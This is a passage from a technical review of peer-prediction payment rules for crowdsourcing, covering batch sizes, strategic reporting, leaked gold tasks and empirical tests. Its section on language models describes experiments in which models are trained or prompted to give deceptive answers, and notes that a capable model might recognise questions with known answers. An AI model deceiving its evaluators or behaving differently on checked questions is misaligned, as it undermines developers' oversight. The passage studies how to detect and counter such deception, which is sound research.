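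A variable number of tasks also makes new measures possible. Kong and Schoenebeck's forecasting rule pays a worker for how much her reports help to predict her peer's. The operator can't pay this amount exactly on average with any fixed number of tasks, but can do so by continuing until the worker repeats her first report. The worker then gains a point if the peer's reports on the first and last tasks match, and loses one if the peer's reports on the first two tasks match. This takes at most K + 1 tasks on average. Unlike the determinant, the measure is positive whenever the reports are related, but it keeps only the worker honest, so the peer needs a separate payment. The worker's payment is also noisy, since the less skilled worker would average 0.03 points with a standard deviation of 0.51.

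A faster version needs at most three tasks on average for any number of answers, but in some cases it pays more the longer the batch lasts. A worker could then prolong the batch by avoiding her first answer.

The average number of tasks is a poor way to compare rules because it can be reduced almost to one. Nine times out of ten, the operator can stop after one task and pay nothing, and otherwise run the full procedure and pay ten times as much. With the four-task determinant payment, this takes 1.3 tasks on average, but the standard deviation of the less skilled worker's payment rises from 0.77 to about 2.4.

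### Choosing a batch size

The theoretical minimum is therefore a poor guide to batch size, especially when there are many possible answers. Suppose two workers who make no mistakes give ratings from one to five stars, all equally common, on the minimum of ten tasks. With Kong's two fixed groups, they earn nothing unless every rating occurs exactly once in each group, which happens in about 0.15% of batches. Averaging over all divisions raises the share of batches in which they earn anything to about 1.2%. Because fewer possible answers reduce this problem, an operator that only needs to know whether a photograph breaks the rules should ask a yes/no question.

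For yes/no questions and workers who are right nine times in ten, 20 to 30 shared photographs are a reasonable start. For workers like the less skilled one, the operator should plan for a few hundred or use gold tasks. It doesn't have to assign the few hundred all at once. Over ten batches of 20, the less skilled worker's average pay per batch has a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.035 for a single batch of 200. Smaller batches let the operator pay sooner, and the added noise is modest if workers stay long enough for their pay to average out.

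Larger batches also allow payments that motivate effort better. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* considers a requester who wants to maximize the value of two workers' answers minus their pay. The best truthful scheme pays a fixed prize if the workers' reports are at least as informative as a chosen standard, and nothing otherwise. This cut-off would require infinitely many tasks, but polynomials of increasing degree can approximate it, and one of degree d needs only d tasks.

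## Behaviour the uniform-strategy model leaves out

Workers who can see a whole batch before submitting may not decide on each task separately. Frongillo gives the example of students who adjust the grades they give so that they don't fail every classmate. The guarantees so far do not cover such adjustments, or several other things workers plausibly do.

### Reports that depend on the whole batch

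*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes the usual defence of uniform strategies, which is that the operator can shuffle the tasks so that workers can't tell them apart. Shuffling stops a worker from planning to treat the fifth photograph differently from the second, but she can still change her report on the fifth because of what she saw in the second.

Kong's determinant rule keeps part of its guarantee here. Frongillo proves that if the peers use uniform strategies, no joint-task strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty. The simplest case has four yes/no photographs in two pairs. If the worker gives the same report on both photographs in a pair, that pair's determinant is zero. If she saw the same thing in both, the peer is equally likely to report "yes" on either, so the determinant averages zero whatever she reports. Only a pair in which she saw one violation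 and one harmless photograph can affect her expected pay.

Suppose half the photographs break the rules, and both workers have the less skilled worker's accuracy. An honest peer reports "yes" 59% of the time when the worker saw a violation and 34% of the time when she didn't. The expected determinant for a mixed pair is therefore about 0.25 if she reports honestly and −0.25 if she swaps the two answers. The product of the two determinants is highest if she is honest in both pairs or swaps in both.

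Both pairs are mixed in only about a quarter of batches. In the rest, nothing a grader reports changes her expected pay, so if she saw four failing essays, she could pass two of them at no cost. Such changes cost more in larger groups. If she saw nine violations and one harmless photograph in a group of ten, changing one "yes" to "no" would lower her expected pay by a ninth.

With three or more answers there are further ties. A worker can report honestly in one group and rotate the labels in the other (0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0) without losing anything. The operator would then receive labels that mean different things in the two groups. The worker has to know the groups to do this, so the operator should keep the groups secret.

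The result fails if the peer's strategy isn't uniform. In the earlier example, the peer always reported high, low, high, low, and copying that pattern paid more than honesty. The remedy is to give each worker the tasks in a separate random order, as Kong's rule already requires. Two workers who answer by position then produce unrelated reports and earn nothing on average. However, if both can see labels on the photographs, such as file names, they can sort by those labels to restore a common order.

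Shnayder and colleagues' earlier result on linear rules covers a worker who varies her reporting rule from task to task, but not one whose report on a task depends on what she saw in the others. In that second case, the operator's choice of photographs for measuring chance agreement matters.

Suppose the possible answers are harmless, mild and serious, and an honest peer's reports are related to the worker's observations as follows.

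| Worker observes | Peer reports "harmless" | Peer reports "mild" | Peer reports "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Mild | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Serious | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Each observation makes every other answer from the peer less likely than usual, so honesty is the best uniform strategy under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. But suppose a worker and her peer share all three photographs in a batch, and she has seen one mild violation and two serious ones. The operator rewards agreement on the same photograph and subtracts agreement between her report on one photograph and the peer's report on another. If she calls the mild violation "harmless", the peer agrees 45% of the time on that photograph and 5% of the time on the other two, a difference of 40 points. If she calls it "mild", the figures are 35% and 20%, a difference of only 15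 points, so she expects a higher score from misreporting it.

The problem disappears if the operator subtracts her report's agreement with the peer's reports on photographs she didn't judge. The differences are then 45 − 50 = −5 points for "harmless" and 35 − 25 = 10 for "mild". What she saw elsewhere in the batch no longer helps her predict any of these numbers, so she can't gain from a joint-task strategy against a uniform peer. The same reasoning applies to gold scores computed separately for each report, provided the tasks are independent.

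*Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) introduces matching agreement, a rule for workers who may base each answer on everything they have seen across tasks. The rule is informed truthful even then, so no group can earn more than an honest one, and groups whose reports are uninformative earn strictly less. Like most such rules, it is not DUSIC, because honesty is a worker's best strategy only if they expect their peers to be honest.

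### Shared cues and copied answers

Rules based on peers' reports also assume that the truth is the only thing that makes two workers agree. For yes/no tasks, agreement beyond chance is equal to

2 · [P(0) · P(1) · R · R′ + c],

where R and R′ are the two workers' diagonal scores and c is the average covariance between their reports among photographs with the same truth. If the workers make independent mistakes, c is zero, which gives the formula from the discussion of Deep Bayesian Trust. A shared cue makes c positive. For the workers who went by the last digit of the file name, R = R′ = 0 but c is 0.25, which is why they earned 0.5 points each, against 0.125 for two honest workers with the less skilled worker's accuracy.

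A small share of such workers is enough to tempt the others. Suppose a share s of the peers follow the file names and the rest work honestly. An honest worker expects 0.125(1 − s) points and a worker who follows the file names expects 0.5s, so ignoring effort, following the file names pays better once more than 20% of peers do it. If each point pays 16 cents and honest work takes one cent of effort per photograph, the threshold falls to 10%.

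Gao and colleagues point out that such cues are easy to find. A reviewer can rate a restaurant by its decor without eating there, or a film by its trailer. Workers can also share a cue without intending to cheat. If the same captions mislead two workers who examine every photograph carefully, c is positive and a rule based on agreement will overestimate their accuracy.

The operator can look for the problem on gold photographs. Two workers who each flag 20% of harmless photographs should both flag about 4% of them if their mistakes are independent. If they both flag 12%, their mistakes probably have a common source.

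The most general remedy, described earlier, is for the operator to check some reports against trusted answers and pay a constant for the rest. Kong mentions an alternative from work with Schoenebeck, which assumes that more sophisticated workers know what less sophisticated ones believe. Someone who has read an essay can presumably guess what a person who only noticed its length would say, but it is harder for that person to guess what the reader would say. This alternative helps only if careful workers also see the cue.

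Gold tasks expose workers who follow file names, but not workers who copy from a colleague. Suppose five workers receive the same batch of 200 photographs, one of them examines it honestly, and the other four submit her answers. All five have R = 0.5 and earn $3 at β = $6, but the four who copied have avoided $2 worth of effort. The operator estimates everyone's accuracy correctly but pays five workers for one independent set of answers. The only sign of copying is that all five make identical mistakes. An operator can limit the damage by giving workers batches that overlap very little, so that a colleague's answers cover only a small part of each batch.

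### Gold tasks that workers recognise

Gold checks work only if workers can't distinguish the gold tasks from the others. Suppose workers have passed around the answers to a share ℓ of the gold photographs. A worker who uses the leaked answers and guesses on everything else has R = ℓ. If the less skilled worker uses them and also examines the remaining photographs, her R rises to ℓ + 0.5(1 − ℓ). Examining them adds 0.5(1 − ℓ) to her R and still costs her about $2 for the batch. At β = $6, that is worth doing only if less than a third of the gold answers have leaked.

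The operator can compensate for a partial leak by raising the pay. With half the answers leaked, β has to exceed $8 instead of $4. Once all have leaked, no rate of pay is high enough, because everyone already has the maximum score.

A worker may also recognise gold photographs without knowing their answers, perhaps because they look older than the rest. If a batch of 200 contains 30 gold photographs and she recognises them all, she can examine those 30 at a cost of 30 cents, guess on the other 170, and earn the same $3 as an honest worker. Raising β doesn't help either, since the other 170 photographs don't affect her pay.

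Either kind of leak should produce a gap between workers' scores on old and newly prepared gold photographs. A worker who recognises gold tasks will also tend to score high on them but agree little with peers on other tasks. The operator can retire gold photographs after a few uses, which requires fewer new photographs under Deep Bayesian Trust because only its first few workers see any.

### Impressions finer than the available answers

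The reporting matrix describes a worker who arrives at one of the K answers and then decides whether to report it. A grader usually has a finer impression of an essay than "high" or "low", and has to choose a threshold between them. Honesty alone therefore doesn't determine the report, and the operator would like everyone to use the same threshold.

In the earlier example from Frongillo and colleagues, workers under agreement pay drifted towards reporting "low" for everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score prevents that collapse, but it doesn't let the operator choose the threshold. Suppose, in the same model with normally distributed quality and noise, that a teacher wants "high" to mean an impression above 1, which is true of about 24% of impressions. Under the score, a grader does best to report "high" whenever her impression makes a "high" from her peer more likely than 24%, which is the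 case for any impression above 0.27. Graders with impressions between 0.27 and 1 therefore have a reason to report "high" as well. As they switch, the common threshold falls, and the same incentive keeps lowering it until it reaches 0, where "high" identifies the best half of essays instead of the best quarter the teacher wanted.

Frongillo and colleagues find similar behaviour under the determinant rule and under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks workers to predict one another's answers as well as give their own. In many cases there is only one finite equilibrium threshold, and it depends on how impressions are distributed, not on what the operator announces.

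Finer impressions also remove the determinant rule's protection against joint-task strategies. That protection relied on a worker being indifferent when she had seen the same answer twice, and Frongillo notes that differences between impressions break such ties. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a worker's impressions of the two essays in a pair are −0.2 and −1.5. If she grades honestly, she reports "low" for both and the determinant is zero. But an honest peer will report "high" on the first with probability 0.47 and on the second with probability 0.27, so she can raise the expected determinant to 0.20 by calling the first essay "high". If she faces the same situation in the other pair, she earns more on average by ranking the essays within each pair than by grading them.

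As a remedy, Frongillo and colleagues propose asking workers for more detail than the operator needs. Workers report "low", "medium" or "high" under Correlated Agreement, and the operator converts these reports into a final "low" or "high". In the normal model, adjusting the scoring parameters gives the operator a wider choice of stable thresholds than rules with only two answers do.

Gold answers give the operator more direct control. Under the rule that pays 10 points for a correct "no" and 15 for a correct "yes", a worker who thinks a violation has probability p should report "yes" whenever 15p exceeds 10(1 − p), which means p is above 0.4. An operator that wants a stricter threshold can raise the points for a correct "no". Honest work is then dominant if "honest" means applying the threshold set by the points.

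### More than one level of effort

In the basic model, a worker either does a task or skips it, but workers can also do many tasks quickly and less well. In Kong's later paper, Alice evaluates product quality and has three options. In the matrices below, the rows show what she would conclude with full effort (bad, then good) and the columns show what she actually observes. The last column gives how much the answers are worth to the requester if Alice's peer takes a quick look, which costs the peer 1.

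| Alice's effort | Cost | Matrix | Determinant | Value to requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] | 0 | 0 |
| Quick look | 1 | [[1, 0], [0.4, 0.6]] | 0.6 | 15 |
| Careful look | 10 | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]] | 0.6 | 50 |

The careful look is worth 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 to the requester after subtracting both workers' effort, and the quick look is worth 15 − 1 − 1 = 13. But the determinant rule pays Alice the same for both, because their determinants are equal. If she works at all, she will choose the quick look, however high the pay is.

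Gold answers don't solve this automatically. With two possible answers, the diagonal score is equal to the determinant, so it is also 0.6 for both kinds of work. What helps is to give the two answers different weights. Suppose the requester has full-effort answers for some products and scores Alice by

T[bad, bad] + 2.4 · T[good, good] − 2.4,

and pays 33 times this score. The careful look earns 10.56, or 0.56 after effort. The quick look earns 1.32, or 0.32 after effort, and always answering "good" earns nothing. Careful, honest work is the best option, though only just. If a quick look recognised 61% of good products instead of 60%, it would net 1.11 and Alice would choose it again. A requester could rely on such a score only if it knew workers' error rates very precisely.

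Kong's own solution replaces the determinant with a family of measures called *volume mutual information*. When there are two possible answers, a worker's four extreme strategies are to report honestly, reverse everything, always say "bad" and always say "good". On a diagram of possible report patterns, these are the corners of a parallelogram, and mixtures of them fill its interior. If she garbles her observations first, her possible report patterns form a smaller parallelogram inside the original, so paying for the area, which is proportional to the determinant, deters garbling.

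The requester can give some parts of the diagram more weight than others. Garbling still shrinks the region to one inside the old one, so the weighted area can't increase and honest reporting remains weakly dominant. But two patterns with the same area may have different weighted areas. Putting more weight in the centre reduces the pay for one-sided errors, like those of the quick look, relative to evenly split errors.

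Kong works out one such rule, which needs eight tasks. If bad and good products are equally common and the peer reports the full-effort answers, the rule pays about 9% more for the careful look than for the quick one. This difference is so small that the requester would have to pay Alice about 114 to make the careful look worth its extra cost of 9.

Concentrating the weight around the pattern that the requester wants makes the difference larger, and in the limit gives the fixed prize for meeting a standard, discussed under batch sizes. Sharper weights need more tasks, and the three increasingly sharp versions that Kong plots would need at least 36, 96 and 196 tasks. The requester must also know how common each answer is and what each level of effort costs. Honest reporting is still dominant, but the intended effort is only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither worker can gain more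 than a small amount by changing how hard she works.

### Rewards that are not proportional to the score

DUSIC concerns a worker's average score, but workers don't always want to maximise that, as the earlier example of a bonus for high scores showed. A worker who dislikes risk may also prefer a safe score to a risky one with a higher average.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of scores. A rule is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, for every threshold t and every other strategy,

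Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(other score ≥ t).

The definition is met exactly when honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk and however the operator turns scores into rewards. It assumes that the peer is honest, so it describes an equilibrium and doesn't imply that honesty is best whatever other workers do.

The determinant rule fails this test. A worker who always answers "yes" scores exactly zero in every batch, while an honest worker can score below zero. With the steadiest four-task version, the less skilled honest workers scored below zero in about 8% of batches, so at t = 0 honesty succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with 100% for always answering "yes". A worker who would lose their account after a negative score therefore has a good reason to answer "yes" every time without looking at the photographs.

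The lottery described earlier makes any rule with bounded scores pass the test if honesty already has the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues credit this idea to Miller and colleagues, who proposed it for workers who dislike risk. The lottery can greatly reduce a score's *sensitivity*, which is the change in its average with effort, divided by its standard deviation. For agreement pay over 100 tasks, a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Splitting the tasks into K separate subsets, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results raises it by a factor of √K.

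Their new rule, *enforced agreement*, avoids lotteries for yes/no tasks by fixing the number of times each answer counts. Suppose a worker judges 20 flagged photographs and the operator has decided in advance to count 12 reports of "no" and 8 of "yes". If she reports 14 and 6, the operator changes two randomly chosen "no" reports to "yes" and then counts matches with the peer. With two workers of the less skilled worker's accuracy, the probabilities of a match are:

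| Worker observes | Report counted as "no" | Report counted as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Violation | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If she saw 14 harmless photographs and 6 violations and reports them honestly, she expects 12 × 0.70 + 6 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.30 = 12.3 matches. If she answers "no" to everything, the operator changes eight reports at random and she expects 10.5. Because the totals are fixed, misreporting can only replace likely matches with less likely ones, which shifts the whole distribution of matches down, not just its average. Fixing the totals therefore removes the advantage of overusing the common answer.

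In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, Zhang and colleagues combined this rule with a bonus for scores above a fixed threshold. The combination achieved the desired effort at a lower cost than any other rule they tried, including rules with payments proportional to the score. The savings were larger when the requester wanted more effort.

With three possible answers, the rule's guarantee holds only if, for each answer, a peer is equally likely to give it whichever of the other two the worker saw. Otherwise, the operator has to know how workers' observations are related even to ensure that honesty has the highest average payment.

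Enforced agreement also doesn't remove the problem of idle peers. If the peer always answers "no", 12 reports match whatever the worker does, so she has no reason to make an effort. Two honest workers would average about 12.4 matches, hardly more than the 12 that two idle workers would get. Counting 10 of each answer instead widens the gap, to about 11.9 matches for two honest workers and 10 for two idle ones, but a worker with an idle peer still gains nothing by being honest.

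An operator with gold photographs drawn at random from the queue could apply the same adjustment to workers' reports on them and count correct answers instead of matches. The same proof works with the truth in place of the peer's report. Honesty then gives a worker the best distribution of scores whatever the other workers do, and a large enough reward will compensate for the effort.

Stochastic dominance covers rewards for reaching a fixed score, but not rewards for rank. Zhang and colleagues point out that workers' scores are correlated, so a strategy that worsens a worker's own scores may still help her finish ahead of others more often. An operator that wants to reward roughly the top tenth of its workers can instead use past batches to estimate the score needed and announce it in advance.

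## Testing whether a payment rule delivers

Simulations and experiments can show how a payment rule performs with a limited number of tasks, with real answers, or with people who haven't read the proof. But a test of dominance has to compare different rewards than a test of equilibrium does.

### Comparing rewards in a mixed crowd

To test an equilibrium, a researcher checks whether one worker loses by deviating from an honest crowd, and usually also whether an honest crowd earns more than one in which everyone deviates. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, made both comparisons with four weeks of hourly data on nitrogen dioxide at 116 locations in Strasbourg. They simulated a sensor at each location that reported one of four pollution levels, and scored the sensors with a version of the Peer Truth Serum that estimates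 from the reports how rare each answer is. Sensors averaged 6.8 points when all were honest, 2.3 when all merged the four levels into two, and 0 when all reported "low". A single sensor that reported at random while the others were honest averaged about 0.

These figures don't show what an honest sensor would earn if the others all merged levels or reported at random. To test dominance, a researcher has to fix the others' strategies, switch one worker from honesty to something else, and see whether that worker's pay falls. The test then has to be repeated for many combinations of the others' strategies, including unlikely ones.

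The difference matters for the payment rules in this literature. The table shows expected scores before subtracting effort, each on its rule's own scale. It assumes that half of the photographs break the rules and that everyone has the less skilled worker's accuracy. In the mixed crowd, a third of the peers answer honestly, a third guess and a third reverse every answer. The scores for the determinant rule assume ten shared photographs.

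| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone guesses | Everyone reverses | Honest worker in mixed crowd | Guesser in mixed crowd | Reverser in mixed crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kong's determinant rule | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Deep Bayesian Trust | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule looks good when everyone uses the same strategy, but in the mixed crowd it pays honest workers nothing on average, because the effects of honest and reversing peers cancel out. Only Deep Bayesian Trust pays honest workers strictly more than both other groups.

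### The Deep Bayesian Trust simulations

Goel and Faltings simulated a crowd much like this one, with 780 workers arriving in the four rounds described earlier. Each worker was equally likely to be honest, to answer without regard to the task, or to reverse every answer to a yes/no question. Goel and Faltings drew each worker's accuracy on the two kinds of task separately, from a distribution with an average of 83%. Honest workers' diagonal scores should therefore average about 0.67.

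Honest workers' rewards clustered around a positive value, heuristic workers' around zero, and reversing workers' around a negative value. Goel and Faltings then varied the number of tasks that workers shared with their references, running each setting 100 times, and the average rewards stayed in the same order. They report similar results when they drew accuracies uniformly from 50% to 100%.

This is good evidence that the correction for peers' errors can work with a limited number of shared tasks, at least on average. Honest workers still earned more when two thirds of the crowd were guessing or reversing their answers. But the simulation covers only one mix of strategies, and its workers make independent mistakes, as the proof requires. It also has almost no workers outside the guarantee. With the first distribution of accuracies, only about 0.4% of workers (roughly three of the 780) fail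 the ability condition for yes/no tasks. A harder test would include crowds in which nearly everyone guesses, and give some workers a common source of error.

Goel and Faltings also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers answered difficult yes/no questions about natural language. Under the mechanism, they spent more time on the tasks and their average accuracy improved. Goel and Faltings call the study preliminary and don't give the number of workers or the size of the improvement.

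Even a large improvement in workers' answers would be little evidence of dominance. Workers may try harder whenever they hear that their pay depends on accuracy, and a simpler bonus might have had the same effect. To test dominance, an experiment would have to vary what workers believe about their peers. For example, a researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of the workers that most of their peers are guessing. If the mechanism works as intended and workers understand it, both halves should work equally hard.

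### Switching one grader at a time

In a simulated crowd, honest workers may earn more than others partly because they happened to get easier tasks or better peers. Burrell and Schoenebeck removed this source of error in their simulations of peer grading. They scored a class of 100 students, switched one honest student to a different strategy, and scored the class again with the same submissions, impressions and random draws, so any change in that student's rank must come from the switch. They repeated this 100 times for each strategy, with between 10 and 90 of the students already using it.

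The six strategies included giving everyone the top grade and "hedging", or reporting a grade halfway between one's own impression and the usual grade. Hedging worked well under a simple rule that paid students for being close to a submission's average grade, whether few or many others hedged. When most of the class gave everyone the top grade, a student benefited from doing the same under almost every rule in the main comparison.

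The exception was a rule that compares how likely two grades are to occur together on the same submission with how likely they are to occur on different ones, using a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. Under this rule, switching essentially never improved a student's average rank. However, its formal guarantee is only approximate strong truthfulness, which concerns equilibria. A rule can therefore pass a demanding mixed-crowd test without making truthful reporting a dominant strategy. None of the six strategies reversed the grading scale, which defeats many rules based on agreement.

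Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested *measurement integrity*, or how closely a student's reward reflects the quality of her grading. In these simulations, 500 honest students each graded four submissions per assignment. The simple rule that paid for closeness to the average did very well, and most peer-prediction rules did worse. Across both sets of tests, the rules that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic grading. Similar tests on four semesters of real grades from an algorithms course gave noisier results but largely the same pattern.

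They left Kong's determinant rule out of the main comparison because it would have paid every student zero. Grades ran from 0 to 10, so the rule needed at least 22 shared submissions, but each student graded only four per assignment.

### Tests on real answers

Real batches often contain questions with very different base rates. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, studied users of a maps platform who answered yes/no questions about places, such as whether a restaurant is noisy or serves wine. In their example, a simple extension of Correlated Agreement fails on three such questions. When paired with an honest peer, an honest worker averages about −0.08 points, while a worker who always gives the same answer averages about 0.15. Their own version adjusts the scores for the base rates of the questions used to measure chance agreement.

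To test their rule, Mandal and colleagues took the patterns of answers to about 20,900 combinations of region, type of business and question, and treated them as honest. In the main test, 80% of simulated workers were honest and the other 20% all answered "yes", all answered "no" or all answered at random. Honest workers earned more on average than the others in each of the 204 pairs of region and business type, and Mandal and colleagues report the same advantage for other shares of honest workers. Under two rival rules that score each question separately, some deviation paid better than honesty once enough workers adopted it.

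This test uses a mixed crowd and realistic questions, but it covers few strategies. It leaves out reversing every answer, and including that strategy would probably have changed the result. In the simpler case where all questions have the same base rate, an honest worker's average score falls below zero once more than half of her peers reverse their answers. Such a result would not contradict the guarantee that Mandal and colleagues prove, which is informed truthfulness.

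Liu and Chen tested a different part of the argument for their truth serum, namely whether scores based on peers' reports match the scores that known answers would give. They used seven sets of yes/no judgments about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The table compares the crowd's true diagonal score, calculated from published error rates, with the score implied by error rates that Liu and Chen estimated from agreement among peers. The last column shows how far individual workers' 1/Prior scores were from their true values.

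| Questions | True crowd score | Estimated crowd score | Mean squared error of workers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, study 1a | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| State capitals, study 1b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| State capitals, study 1c | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Art prices, study 4a | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Art prices, study 4b | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

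A mean squared error of 0.04 means a typical error of 0.2 points, on a scale where a constant answer averages 1 and perfect answers average 2. The truth serum had smaller errors than an earlier peer-based rule in five of the seven sets, equal errors in one and larger errors in one.

Liu and Chen conclude that their estimates work reasonably well for every topic except skin lesions, but the general knowledge questions seem to be another exception. The truth serum divides by the estimated crowd score, so with an estimate of 0.34 instead of 0.06, a worker's expected pay responds to the truth only about 18% as strongly as it should. The estimates are at or above the true value in all seven sets, probably because people share misconceptions and so agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

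They also tested the method on a forecasting competition in which more than 1,000 people predicted more than 100 geopolitical events over six months. Scores calculated from other forecasters' predictions were close to scores based on what happened.

In both cases, Liu and Chen applied the scores to answers that people had already given. Nobody could respond to the incentives, so the results show how the scores rate answers, not how people would answer if the scores determined their pay. A researcher could use the same data to test dominance by replacing one person's answers with a constant, reversing some of the others' answers, and recalculating the scores.

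### An experiment with student graders

Radanovic and colleagues tested their rule, the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, by rewarding people with course credit instead of money. Students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded one another's work on three quizzes. The researchers divided the students into three groups and rotated three schemes among the groups: a constant bonus, a reward for agreeing with a peer, and the Peer Truth Serum. Teaching assistants' grades served as the correct answers.

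For the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the schemes. For the third, the researchers had each student grade ten.

| Scheme, third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Agreement with a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Constant bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The Peer Truth Serum's advantage was statistically significant against both alternatives, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.0497. The evidence is weak, because two earlier quizzes showed no such advantage and even a mild correction for multiple comparisons would raise both p-values above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each scheme also applied to only one group in the third quiz, so the Peer Truth Serum group may have had better graders.

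The experiment suggests that such a rule may improve grading, but it can't show why. Radanovic and colleagues prove only that honest work is an equilibrium, and they didn't vary what students knew or believed about their classmates' grading. They also capped the total bonus, so students' rewards were not always proportional to their scores.

### Language models and other machine respondents

Researchers have begun to apply these rules to language models, whose answers people may also be unable to check. A developer can use the score to rank models or to reward them during training. In the second case, training takes the place of a worker's reasoning about which answers pay best.

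Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model, the "expert", predict another participant's answer. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to score answers, and trained the larger model to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training worked less well when a model judged the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

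Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the one that pays the most. If the models' beliefs differ, honesty is an approximate equilibrium given enough participants and experts. Neither result establishes dominance, and Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover collusion.

In one experiment, one, two or three of four copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A rule can produce this result if honesty is only an equilibrium.

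A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. Qiu and colleagues also switched one participant at a time and held the other answers fixed, and honest answers scored higher overall in all three mixes. They suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer lowers the score more. The result is encouraging but doesn't show dominance, because it covers one kind of prompted deception and averages over many questions. In a separate comparison of honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

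Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so in practice their method may also depend on outside information. Another concern is that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found similar trends with participants from different model families, but all the models were from 2024 or earlier.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies peer prediction to web pages that a language model summarises for a search engine. To score a page, the system drafts a summary from the other pages, splits it into claims and determines whether each page supports or contradicts them. It then scores the page's agreement with the others using a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with claims as the tasks. The system leaves low-scoring pages out of the final summary, so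 the reward is exposure instead of money. In the paper's experiments, the method made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

Jiang and colleagues claim informed and strong truthfulness, assuming that the other pages are informative on average. They need this assumption because a page's expected score still depends on the other pages. If most of them make the same false claims, an honest page can score worse than a false one. Someone who can publish many pages might be able to cause this deliberately. The system also needs enough claims to keep an honest page from missing the threshold for exposure by chance.

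*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement*, the May 2026 version for federated learning, builds on a rule that offers informed truthfulness. If this version compares clients only with one another, it cannot satisfy DUSIC, by the earlier argument about idle peers.

None of these three applications achieves dominance. A developer who wanted it could score some models on questions with known answers, then use those models' answers to score others, as Deep Bayesian Trust does with workers. But the models would have to make independent mistakes and behave the same way on questions with known answers as on the rest, and a capable model may be able to tell which questions have known answers.

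### A checklist for claims of dominance

1. **Strategy space.** Check that the proof covers skipping the work, answering at random, relabelling and merging answers. If it assumes uniform strategies, ask whether workers could recognise particular tasks or adjust their reports after seeing the whole batch.
2. **Strictness.** Look for ">" instead of "≥", and check that it still holds when every peer is idle or reverses every answer.
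3. **Outside information.** Find out what connects the scores to the truth. If the rule uses only peers' reports and base rates, it cannot be DUSIC. If it uses gold tasks, ask how the operator will keep them secret.
4. **Task count.** See whether the guarantee is exact for a fixed number of tasks or holds only in the limit. Then calculate how much an honest worker's pay would vary in a batch of realistic size.
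5. **Pay level.** Divide the cost of effort by the expected score of the least able worker the operator wants to include, and check that the operator can afford to pay more than this per point. Caps, bonuses and thresholds need a separate check.
6. **Mixed-population test.** Switch one worker at a time while holding everyone else fixed, in crowds that range from fully honest to fully idle or reversed. Include some workers who share mistakes, and subtract the cost of effort before comparing rewards.
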